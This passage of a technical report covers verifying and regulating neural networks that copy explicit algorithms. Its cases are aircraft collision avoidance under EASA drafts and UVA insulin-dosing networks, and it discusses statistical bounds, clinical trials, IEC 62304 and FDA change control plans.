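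| Objective in Issue 02 | What the applicant must provide | What the safety net provides | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A measurable bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | No errors on any grid point, so the gap is zero | S-LM-06 (before training) and SU-LM-14 (after training) |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | A comparison with the table at every grid point | SU-LM-11 |
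| IMP-11 | Verification of the implemented model against its requirements | The same comparison | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

The case for LM-10 is the most convincing, provided that EASA accepts the table as the requirement and the system rounds its inputs to the grid. The engineers check every possible input, whereas an ordinary test campaign checks only a sample. The case for LM-04 is more complicated under the new draft. Christensen and colleagues call the split an advantage because the comparison fully satisfies the objective that applies after training. But they acknowledge that, at least for large networks, the bounds from available theory are too loose for the objective that applies before training. Engineers can only run the comparison on a finished network, so it does not satisfy that earlier objective, and an applicant would need to agree on another argument with EASA.

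IMP-11 concerns the version on the aircraft. As with the weight estimator, a different rounding step can change a network's output, which could change the advisory selected when two are nearly tied. Engineers would need to run the comparison on the onboard version too, or show that it gives identical outputs at every grid point. Either is possible in principle because the grid is finite.

Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and the draft ED-324 also goes no higher than level C. If a safety assessment put the collision-avoidance network at level B, these limits would exclude it despite the exhaustive check, while the weight estimator with its statistical requirements could go ahead. The limit is a sensible precaution with a new technology,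 but it does not depend on how completely engineers can check a particular network.

### The rules in December 2026

EASA has no binding technical rules for learned components yet. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*).

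In the meantime, applicants work from the concept papers, which are guidance that EASA can refer to in individual certification projects. Issue 02, from 2024, covers only machine learning, though EASA observes in it that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based (symbolic) AI, in which people write down rules or facts. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or be absent.

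The letters S, U, R and K in the labels of EASA's new objectives probably show which techniques each objective covers, with S for supervised, U for unsupervised, R for reinforcement and K for knowledge-based. If so, SU-LM-11, the successor to LM-10, does not apply to reinforcement learning, and a controller trained that way has to meet a different objective for verification against its requirements. Two other objectives that Christensen and colleagues mention, SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15, would apply to reinforcement learning, and SURK-DA-15 would also apply to symbolic AI.

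SAE's first ballot on ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue and plans to publish in June 2027 an analysis of what is missing for it.

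A network trained on the ACAS Xu table counts as supervised because it learns from examples with correct answers. A network trained to copy another network that learned by trial and error also counts as supervised, since the term applies regardless of where the examples came from. EASA's data objectives should make this difference in origin visible, because applicants have to verify that the labels in their datasets are correct. For the second network, they would need separate evidence that the original network's actions were right.

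The FAA has started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours minor functions first and, at least initially, networks that stop learning before they enter service. Where existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA use a document called an issue paper to agree on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the agreement for Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function. This level D function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results.

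The Collins network also has an explicit source, since it replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Engineers can run that algorithm to find out what the network should recommend, just as they can look up the answer in the collision-avoidance table.

The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance but does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the agency's recent work on AI but mentions no such approvals, and it describes aircrew assistance as an application that people are still exploring.

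## An insulin-dosing algorithm copied into a small network

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much can push it so low within hours that the person loses consciousness. Automated systems handle part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it.

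Researchers at the University of Virginia wanted a controller small enough to run inside an insulin pump, where memory and battery power are limited. Like Collins with its cruise-level function, they had a working algorithm that needed a lot of computation, so they trained a network to replace it. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed two such networks to be tested in people, and that these were the first neural networks used to deliver insulin to humans.

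### How the original algorithm chooses a dose

The original algorithm uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step, a computer predicts how glucose would change under different sequences of future doses and finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function. The pump delivers only the first dose. Five minutes later, the computer receives a new glucose reading and repeats the calculation, so a bad prediction affects one dose before the next reading can correct it.

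The designers declared these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Patient model | Equations for glucose, for insulin under the skin, in the blood and where it acts, and for unexplained changes such as meals |
| Cost on glucose | Grows with the squared distance between predicted glucose and a path leading to 120 mg/dL |
| Cost on low glucose | Grows with the square of any predicted fall below 70 mg/dL |
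| Cost on insulin | Grows with the squared departure from the patient's usual background rate |
| Limits | Between zero and one unit per minute, changing by at most 0.05 from one step to the next |

Together they form the specification. Some of the cost weights depend on the situation. The weight on glucose falls as the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses (the "insulin on board") rises, so the algorithm can dose aggressively at the start of a meal and more cautiously later. The weight on insulin falls when glucose is rising quickly.

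To keep the optimisation simple, the designers also replaced the specification's underlying equations with a linear approximation around a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. In the original equations, the same extra insulin removes glucose twice as fast at 240 mg/dL as at 120, but in the approximation its effect is the same at every level. The algorithm therefore underestimates the effect of a dose at 240. The frequent readings and the falling weight on glucose probably compensate for much of this, but a network trained on the algorithm's doses inherits the approximation.

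### Exact copies

Some controllers of this kind can be copied into a network without any error. Take a much simpler one that gives a single dose. Let g be the number of mg/dL by which glucose will exceed 120 without that dose, and suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The controller picks the dose u, between 0 and 2 units, that minimises

(g − 50u)² + 2500u²

Without the limits, the best dose would be 50g / (2500 + 2500), or g/100. With them, the answer has three straight pieces:

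| Forecast without a dose | g | Best dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg/dL | −20 | 0 (lower limit) |
| 170 mg/dL | 50 | 0.5 |
| 270 mg/dL | 150 | 1.5 |
| 370 mg/dL | 250 | 2 (upper limit) |

A function made of straight pieces is called piecewise affine, and a ReLU network computes functions of exactly this type. Two units are enough here:

u = max(0, g/100) − max(0, g/100 − 2)

An engineer can explain every number in this network, unlike those in the trained networks of earlier sections. The 2 is the dose limit, and the 1/100 comes from insulin's effect and the cost weight on insulin. If the designers raise that weight from 2500 to 7500, the 1/100 becomes 1/200 and nothing else changes. They can recompile the network exactly, without any training.

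The same holds in principle for any controller with a linear model, fixed quadratic costs and linear limits, because its best action is a piecewise affine function of the state. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a ReLU network of a size known in advance can represent any such function exactly.

That size can be enormous, however. Each piece corresponds to a different set of limits that the best plan reaches. The Virginia optimisation has 120 limits, so there are up to 2¹²⁰ sets, though nearly all of them are impossible. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) reports that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of states and limits, and that the number of ReLU units needed for an exact copy grows exponentially with the number of pieces.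 The paper proposes using HardTanh units, which leave values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clip values outside that range to the nearer of the two. Because they cut off at both ends instead of one, networks built from them usually need far fewer units and layers. The example above needs only one unit: u = 1 + HardTanh(g/100 − 1).

The theorem doesn't cover the Virginia algorithm as a whole, because the algorithm's cost weights change with the insulin on board and the glucose trend. Even where an exact network exists, training may not find it.

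### Training on simulated patients

The Virginia network receives eight numbers: the five quantities in the patient model, an estimate of unexplained changes such as meals, the glucose trend and the insulin on board. A grid with only 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion points, so comparing the network with the algorithm at every point, as Christensen and colleagues did for aircraft, would take a great deal of computation. Engineers can still run the original algorithm on any state they choose and get the dose the network should give.

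Castillo and colleagues therefore sampled the algorithm's doses by connecting it to a simulator with 100 virtual patients. They varied the meals, exercise, insulin type and insulin sensitivity. Over 4.5 million simulated days, they recorded the state and the algorithm's dose every five minutes, which gave about 1.3 billion examples.

Most of these examples are nearly identical, because patients spend most of their time in ordinary states. A network trained on all of them would learn those states well and the rare ones badly. Castillo and colleagues filtered the examples, keeping a new one only if it differed enough from every example already kept. They counted differences in the dose as well as in the state, so the filter kept more examples where a small change in the patient's condition calls for a very different dose. In one comparison, counting the dose cut the largest dose difference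 between a discarded example and its nearest kept neighbour by a factor of 47 and less than doubled the size of the dataset. Overall, filtering made the networks about four times as accurate.

The filter also gives a rough test of whether the simulations have covered enough. Towards the end, it rejected 98% of new examples at the coarsest setting but only 76% at the finest, where nearly a quarter of the new states were still unlike anything in the dataset. Castillo and colleagues conclude that their data contain almost everything they need, but only the coarsest result suggests that further simulation would add little.

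The finished network has 24 layers of 16 units and takes up 41 kilobytes. It needs about 1 kilobyte of working memory. A common method of solving the optimisation needs at least 110 kilobytes and took 180 times as long.

As with the aircraft table, designers who change a cost can list the doses that would differ before they train anything, here by running the new optimisation on stored states. They then have to simulate again as well as recalculate the doses, because different doses lead patients into different states. Castillo and colleagues point out that a cost weight or limit can itself be an input to the network, which then learns how the dose depends on it. Designers who foresee a change to that setting can use this method to avoid retraining, provided the training data covers the new value.

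Conventional solvers for these optimisations often come with a proof that their answer lies within a stated tolerance of the true optimum. Castillo and colleagues say that networks need a similar guarantee, and suggest that their method could certify the quality of the training data. That would be useful, but a network trained on excellent data can still make large errors, so the network's own error also needs a bound.

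### A controller that tolerates copying errors

Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* that a well-designed MPC controller is guaranteed to be stable and stay within its limits, but that replacing the optimisation with a network normally loses these guarantees. Some methods preserve them strictly, and others only with a certain probability.

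Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, design the original controller to remain safe even if every action is off by up to some amount η. It plans with limits stricter than the real ones, and stricter still for later steps, because errors can accumulate. A network that copies this controller and is never off by more than η then has the same safety guarantee.

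They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They set the tolerance η at 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of that range. Even with this small tolerance, their formula makes the limits about 27% tighter than the real ones by the end of the 180-step plan. An older method would have been unusable here because it required errors below 10⁻⁴¹.

Hertneck and colleagues solved the optimisation for 1.6 million states and trained a small network on the answers. They then simulated 34,980 runs from random starting points and checked whether the network stayed within η of the original controller throughout. It did in 99.87% of runs. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin to subtract for chance:

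√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of runs, and δ is the accepted chance that the conclusion is wrong. With N = 34,980 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.87 percentage points. Hertneck and colleagues could therefore state with 99% confidence that the controller is stable and respects its limits from at least 99% of starting points. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer, and the network ran more than 200 times faster than the optimisation.

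About 45 runs failed the check because the network exceeded the tolerance at some point. The guarantee no longer covers those runs, but the reactor didn't necessarily become unsafe in any of them.

Unlike earlier work, *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) measures failure by counting unstable runs and broken limits directly, so it needs no original controller for comparison. By default it combines the two counts, equally weighted, into a single score. This score is hard to interpret, because a controller that scores 99% could be stable in every run and still break a limit in 2% of them. Separate figures would be much more useful for an insulin pump.

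*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) also accounts for errors in the model of the robot. It subtracts the mismatch between the model and the real arm from the total disturbance the controller can tolerate, and the remainder is the error permitted in the network. A less accurate model therefore requires a network that copies the controller more accurately. The calculation needs an upper limit on the mismatch, which is reasonable to set for a robot arm but much harder to set for a person, whose response to insulin changes with illness, exercise and stress.

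### What 100,000 clean runs prove

Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin however many runs fail. If none do, a simpler calculation gives a much better bound. Suppose the true chance of failure in a run is p. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the largest p compatible with a clean result, set this equal to δ:

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ) / N

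For 100,000 clean runs and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the failure rate is 13.8 / 100,000, or about 0.014%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in a million such tests would finish without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 0.85% for the same runs.

A rate of 0.014% may still be too high. If each run is one day on an insulin pump, that rate allows a single user about one bad day in 20 years, but among 100,000 users, up to 14 could have a bad day every day. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs.

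It also applies only to the distribution the engineers drew the runs from. If no simulated patient had a fever or a partly blocked tube, the result doesn't cover real patients who do. Even within the distribution, the runs have to be independent. Castillo and colleagues' 4.5 million days come from only 100 virtual patients, and days from the same patient have a lot in common. For predicting how a new patient would fare, N is closer to 100 than to 4.5 million. Even if the network had treated all 100 without a failure, up to 3% of similar patients might still have problems (at 95% confidence).

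Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure lets engineers add runs or retrain the network when it fails the check, and each further attempt is another chance to pass by luck. This is easy to account for if someone counts the attempts, since ten attempts at δ = 10⁻⁶ carry a total risk of passing by luck of at most 10⁻⁵. Each recompiled network needs a new check, preferably with fresh runs.

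### Trials with people

The Virginia group tested two networks in people, with different comparisons.

| | Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Miniature AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Compared with | The original algorithm | Usual treatment |
| Time on the network | 18 hours | 7 days |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1%, against 87.5% | 66.4%, against 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9%, against 1.8% | 1.6%, against 0.9% |
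| Saving | One-sixth of the computation | 11 kB of storage, against about 3,500 kB |

In the first trial, each participant used both algorithms at a hotel, with the same meals and activities. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports rounded times in range of 86% and 87%, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* gives the exact figures. The difference is about 15 minutes over 18 hours. The reduction in computation is far smaller than the factor of 180 that Castillo and colleagues measured, possibly because the trial figure covers more of the system than just the optimisation.

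According to the study's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network is as good as the original. It could have exposed a badly wrong network, but not a rare error. If none of 15 people has a dangerous episode, the true rate could still be as high as 18% per session at 95% confidence, by the same formula used for clean runs. The simulations covered far more situations, and the trial checked a few of them in real bodies.

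AIDANET, the group's newer system, can work without the user announcing meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a trial of its miniature version. No serious adverse events occurred, but with only six participants, the true rate could still be as high as 39% per week. Because the trial compared the network with participants' usual treatment, the glucose results don't show how closely it copies AIDANET.

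*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the small network's doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. For someone whose glucose drops by 50 mg/dL per unit, that is a difference of less than 2 mg/dL per dose. The figure doesn't show whether the doses were too large or too small. At one dose every five minutes, if every dose were too large by that amount, the excess would total about nine units a day, although the controller would normally respond to the falling glucose long before then. The remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure puts no limit on how wrong those are.

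Rodrigues and colleagues also report no deviations when glucose was below 70. This offers limited reassurance because both versions probably stop insulin at that point, and the insulin that causes a low was delivered earlier, while glucose was still normal or high.

It is also unclear what "the original" was. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a network that replaces a conventional MPC algorithm, but give 3,500 kB as the size of "the previous version". The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, calls the system a "new smaller network version", which suggests that the larger version was also a network. If so, the 31.7 thousandths may be the difference between the two networks, which leaves out the larger network's own error. An engineer who wants to trace a dose back to the cost model would have to compare the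 small network directly with the optimisation, which is easy as long as the group keeps the original algorithm.

The same comparison would help after an incident. If several users had low blood sugar two hours after dinner, engineers could run the original algorithm on the recorded states to see whether it would have given smaller doses, much as they could replay the aircraft collisions with the table in control.

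AIDANET as a whole is harder to trace than its network. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) describes two more modules, one that detects meals and doses for them and another that adjusts dosing to the user's recent responses. In a home trial, 34 participants used the full system for a week without giving meal doses themselves, and their average glucose levels were no worse than with current systems, within a margin of 10 mg/dL. The trial is stronger evidence that the system works, but it cannot separate the copied algorithm's contribution from that of the other modules.

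### A meal module trained by trial and error

Glucose rises faster after a meal than injected insulin can act, so a system that waits for a clear rise doses too late. AIDANET's Bolus Priming System gives an early dose when it detects a likely meal. The group tested a version of it in a four-night hotel study, *Evaluation of The Postprandial Impact of Automated Priming Bolus* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), and has since used reinforcement learning to train a new version, BPS_RL.

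Unannounced meals remove the reference that the copied network had. When a user announces a meal, the conventional method calculates the dose from the carbohydrates in it and the patient's own settings, as *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) explains. At 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. When a meal is unannounced, the system isn't told how much the person is eating. A program can instead try doses on simulated patients and learn from a reward for good glucose levels. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes such methods from other groups, including one that rewards keeping glucose steady, as the body does.

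Engineers can then check the module only against the reward, the simulated patients and the results in real patients. They can read the reward and change it, but they can't use it to calculate the right dose in a given state, whereas they can with the MPC costs. The later section on reinforcement learning from formal goals discusses what a more precise goal can add. For simulated meals, engineers could build a partial reference by trying many doses and recording which works best. But the best dose in hindsight depends on the size of the meal, which the module doesn't know when it has to act.

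The rest of AIDANET may limit the harm from a bad priming dose. If the main controller counts that dose as insulin on board, it should deliver less insulin afterwards, but it cannot remove what the pump has already delivered.

*New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (University of Virginia, 2025) reports that computer simulations helped persuade the FDA to allow a trial of the module. According to the registry entry, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, NCT06728059), 16 adults are to use AIDANET with and without the module. The trial can therefore show whether people do better on average with the module, but not whether a particular dose was correct. A copy of the entry on Syfrah listed the trial as still recruiting in May 2026, and no results have been posted.

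UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, written for potential volunteers, describes a larger follow-up study lasting about nine weeks. In it, 50 adults are to spend four weeks on AIDANET with the AI module, two on AIDANET without it and two on a conventional system. This study has no results yet either. It should show much more about ordinary meals than a study lasting a few days, but 50 people are still too few to rule out rare overdoses.

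Close Concerns also reports that the group is working on transformers (the type of network behind large language models) that would calculate doses directly from a user's glucose and insulin history. Engineers can keep using an existing algorithm as the reference if these models learn from its doses. If the models learn from outcomes instead, every dose would have the same problem as the priming module.

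## Medical device rules for tracing requirements and approving changes

The Virginia insulin networks have so far been research devices. A company that wants to sell such a controller must show regulators how its software meets its requirements and how it will handle later changes. Most makers follow IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing and maintaining medical software. In the US, insulin controllers also have their own regulation. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise some changes to a device in advance.

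### Tracing under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes:

| Class | Worst harm the software could contribute to |
|---|---|
| A | None, or only an acceptable risk once safeguards outside the software are counted |
| B | Injury that is not serious |
| C | Death or serious injury |

When choosing a class, developers have to assume that the software will fail. This assumption applies only to that choice, which manufacturers tend to overlook, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. A controller that could order an overdose belongs in class C unless something outside the software reliably prevents the harm.

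Developers link each system requirement to a software requirement and each software requirement to a test, much as they do for aircraft. For classes B and C they also keep a second chain, which starts from what could hurt the patient:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | The patient's glucose falls too low overnight |
| Part of the software | The dose calculation |
| Cause | It keeps ordering insulin on the basis of an old sensor reading |
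| Risk control | Stop insulin if the last reading is more than 20 minutes old |
| Verification | Withhold readings for 21 minutes and check that insulin stops |

After a change, developers have to check whether it adds new causes of harm or interferes with existing risk controls, and then repeat the relevant tests. After retraining, these include every test that involves the network.

The standard has no rules for training data, weights or retraining. It requires a detailed design for every class C "software unit", meaning a part that the maker does not divide further. The Johner Institute asks what such a design could contain, since designing software means dividing it into parts. If the maker treated a whole network as one unit and submitted its architecture and weights as the design, no reviewer could tell from them whether the doses are right. A maker who kept the source algorithm could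 instead submit its equations and cost function, and test the unit by comparing the network's doses with the algorithm's. That seems a reasonable reading of the standard, though an assessor would have to agree.

A revision is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the 2025 committee draft had received just under 1,500 comments and that a second draft was due within weeks. It expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029.

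According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, the second combining classes B and C. Slides from Qualio, a maker of quality-management software, list new planning requirements for AI and suggest an annex on it. But Jama Software's *Webinar Recap IEC 62304 Edition 2*, which features a member of the drafting committee, indicates that AI will not be a significant part of the new edition.

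### Special controls for insulin controllers

The FDA sorts devices into classes I to III by risk. In December 2019 it placed Control-IQ, insulin-dosing software from Tandem Diabetes Care, in class II and created a new device type for it. This type, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, calculates doses from glucose readings and other inputs and sends commands to a pump. Makers of later controllers of this type can use the 510(k) process, in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but they must also meet special controls.

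FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) names twelve risks and the evidence needed for each. The main requirements are:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations, for each type of insulin unless the maker can justify leaving one out
- data collection after the device goes on sale, where the FDA considers it necessary, to watch for rare adverse events
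- a study showing that users can operate the device safely
- tests of what happens when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump
- an analysis tracing every hazard to adequate controls, and showing that the maker has validated every control in the final design
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections

The required trace links hazards to controls, as in IEC 62304. It need not explain why the controller chose a particular dose, so the same list applies to an optimisation and to a network that copies it. The words "final design" matter for recompilation because evidence from the old network does not automatically apply to a retrained one.

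The stored record is useful after an incident but may not contain enough data to trace a dose. The minimum list includes the commands the controller issued but not the glucose readings or internal estimates behind them. Engineers who want to run the source algorithm on the same inputs would also have to store the readings and estimates.

A device change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA submission. Innolitics, a consultancy that catalogues FDA clearances, describes a submission for the Omnipod 5 insulin pump that changed only the performance specifications for compatible glucose sensors. FDA records show that the agency cleared the newer Omnipod 6 algorithm on 29 June 2026, eight weeks after receiving the submission. Preparing the evidence presumably took much longer.

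### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI, issued on 18 August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, summarises the three parts of a plan under the current guidance:

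| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What the maker intends to change, and the performance the changed device should have |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the maker will limit the risks |

In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. For each change, the protocol should cover how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. A traceability table links each change to the methods that apply to it.

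The maker has to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. For example, if each update were allowed to reduce the time users spend in the healthy glucose range by one percentage point, five updates could reduce it by five points.

If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. The maker may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

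A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and generally should not change the patients or conditions the device is meant for. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. Advertising this new ability requires a new submission, even though the monitor performs as well as before at its original task. Changing the plan itself also usually requires a new submission.

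### A plan for one edit to the source

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump with a network that copies a source algorithm, and users report low glucose in the hours after exercise. Engineers run the source on the recorded states and get the same doses, so the network is a faithful copy. The source aims for 120 mg/dL at all times, even though exercise strengthens insulin's effect. The engineers decide to raise the target to 150 mg/dL for six hours after exercise. The FDA review of Omnipod 5, a commercial system, describes a similar Activity mode that users can turn on to set a temporary target of 150 mg/dL.

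In the simple controller from the previous section, the dose was the forecast excess over the target, divided by 100, with a maximum of 2 units. Raising the target has these effects:

| Forecast without a dose | Recent exercise | Old dose | New dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mg/dL | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 170 mg/dL | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 270 mg/dL | yes | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 370 mg/dL | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 170 mg/dL | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |

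At 370 the edit has no effect, because both versions reach the maximum dose. The engineers can see this before training anything and decide whether to lower the maximum after exercise as well.

The maker could also treat the problem as an error in the patient model and correct it. If exercise doubles the effect of a unit of insulin from 50 to 100 mg/dL, the corrected controller gives 0.4 units at a forecast of 170 mg/dL. Raising the target is more cautious here because it cuts the dose to 0.2 units, but it leaves the wrong assumption in the model. The plan has to state which of these numbers the maker may change and how far.

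In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the agreed measure of the right answer) from the one in its protocol. For a copied controller, the reference standard is the source algorithm, so any edit to the source changes the standard. If the plan specified only the current version, it would not cover a repair that edits the source. The plan could instead define the reference as the source algorithm with any post-exercise glucose target from 120 to 160 mg/dL, lasting up to twelve hours.

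The acceptance tests might look like this, with invented limits that a real maker would have to justify clinically:

| Test | Comparison | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the edit on doses | Old and new source, on the same stored states | Doses differ only within six hours of exercise and are never higher than before |
| Agreement with the new source | New network and new source, on 460,000 fresh states | Every dose is within 0.05 units |
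| Bias | The same doses | The average excess is at most 0.001 units per dose, or about 0.3 units a day |
| Unchanged behaviour elsewhere | New and old network, in states without recent exercise | Doses differ by at most 0.05 units, unless the new one is closer to the source |
| Limit at low glucose | New controller, in every state with glucose below 70 mg/dL | No insulin |
| Effect on patients | Old and new controller, on simulated patients who exercise | Less time below 70 after exercise, and at most two percentage points more time above 180 |
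| Onboard copy | Trained and installed network | Identical doses |

By the formula for clean runs, testing 460,000 independent states without a failure gives 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 states would fail. A pump gives 288 doses a day, so a failure rate just below that limit could still mean nearly one bad dose per user per year. The test for unchanged behaviour is stricter than it looks, because two networks each within 0.05 units of the source can differ from each other by 0.10.

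Sampling is not enough for the low-glucose limit. The maker could use a verification program to prove that the network obeys the limit, or enforce it with ordinary code outside the network. Innolitics describes an insulin controller with a separate glucose safety limit that users can set. Engineers can trace a limit like this from requirement to code to test, and retraining doesn't change it. But the limit acts too late to prevent every episode of low glucose, so tests on simulated patients are still necessary. They are also the main check on the edit.

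The protocol should also fix the network's architecture, the training settings and the number of training attempts, and require fresh test states for each attempt. It should specify how users will learn of the change and when the maker would return to the old version.

The FDA might not accept such a plan. The changes it lists as suitable are mostly retraining on new data, accepting new inputs and improving performance for a subgroup. The list is not exhaustive, but a new dosing target differs from these changes because it alters the controller's objective. In one of the FDA's examples, an imaging system needs a new submission if it is to be used with a different dosing regimen for the drug sold with it. The comparison is imperfect, because the FDA does not class the Omnipod 6 algorithm as a combined drug and device product. A maker would be wise to consult the FDA before applying, as the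 guidance encourages, and to ask whether simulations would be enough or the change would need a clinical study.

### The same repair for a network trained on patient data

A company whose network learned from patient records has no target to edit. Its plan would have to describe a better result and a way of training towards it:

| Part of the plan | Network copied from a source | Network trained on patient data |
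|---|---|---|
| Change | Raise the post-exercise target from 120 to 150 mg/dL | Retrain with more exercise sessions to halve the number of lows afterwards |
| New data | Any states, with doses calculated by the source | Recordings from new patients, with rules for whom to include and how to handle missing data |
| Reference standard | The edited source | Experts' judgement of the best dose, or the patient's glucose over the next few hours |
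| Main test | Compare individual doses | Compare rates of low and high glucose, overall and in subgroups |
| Behaviour elsewhere | The source decides which of two different doses is right | The maker can list the differences but has no rule for deciding which dose is right |

Both kinds of evidence in the reference-standard row have drawbacks. Experts may disagree about a dose, and glucose records show only what followed the dose the patient received. The company would also have to keep the test patients' data away from the engineers who train the network.

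Without an explicit specification, a company would need a lot of new evidence to change its controller's blood sugar target. If 10% of exercise sessions currently end in low blood sugar, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5% needs about 430 sessions with each version, or more if the same people contribute several sessions. To show that a rarer event, such as loss of consciousness, happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, the company would need about 30,000 sessions without one. A company with an explicit specification would also need evidence from patients that the new target is right, but could check by computer that the network follows it.

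Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already gone through an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a retrained version that had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and perform no worse than it in subgroups. Doctors can eventually settle on a diagnosis for each patient and compare the software's output with it. There is no such reference answer for an insulin dose, so the dosing company would have to rely much more on average outcomes.

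### Plans authorised so far

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a change plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The number of devices with change plans across all years is probably higher, since *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025.

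At least one controller has a plan for future software changes. According to Innolitics, the clearance for CamAPS FX, a phone app that adjusts a pump's background delivery of insulin, includes one. This doesn't show that the FDA has authorised a plan for retraining a dosing network, because the law also allows plans for devices without AI. The Omnipod 6 algorithm has no such plan.

### European rules

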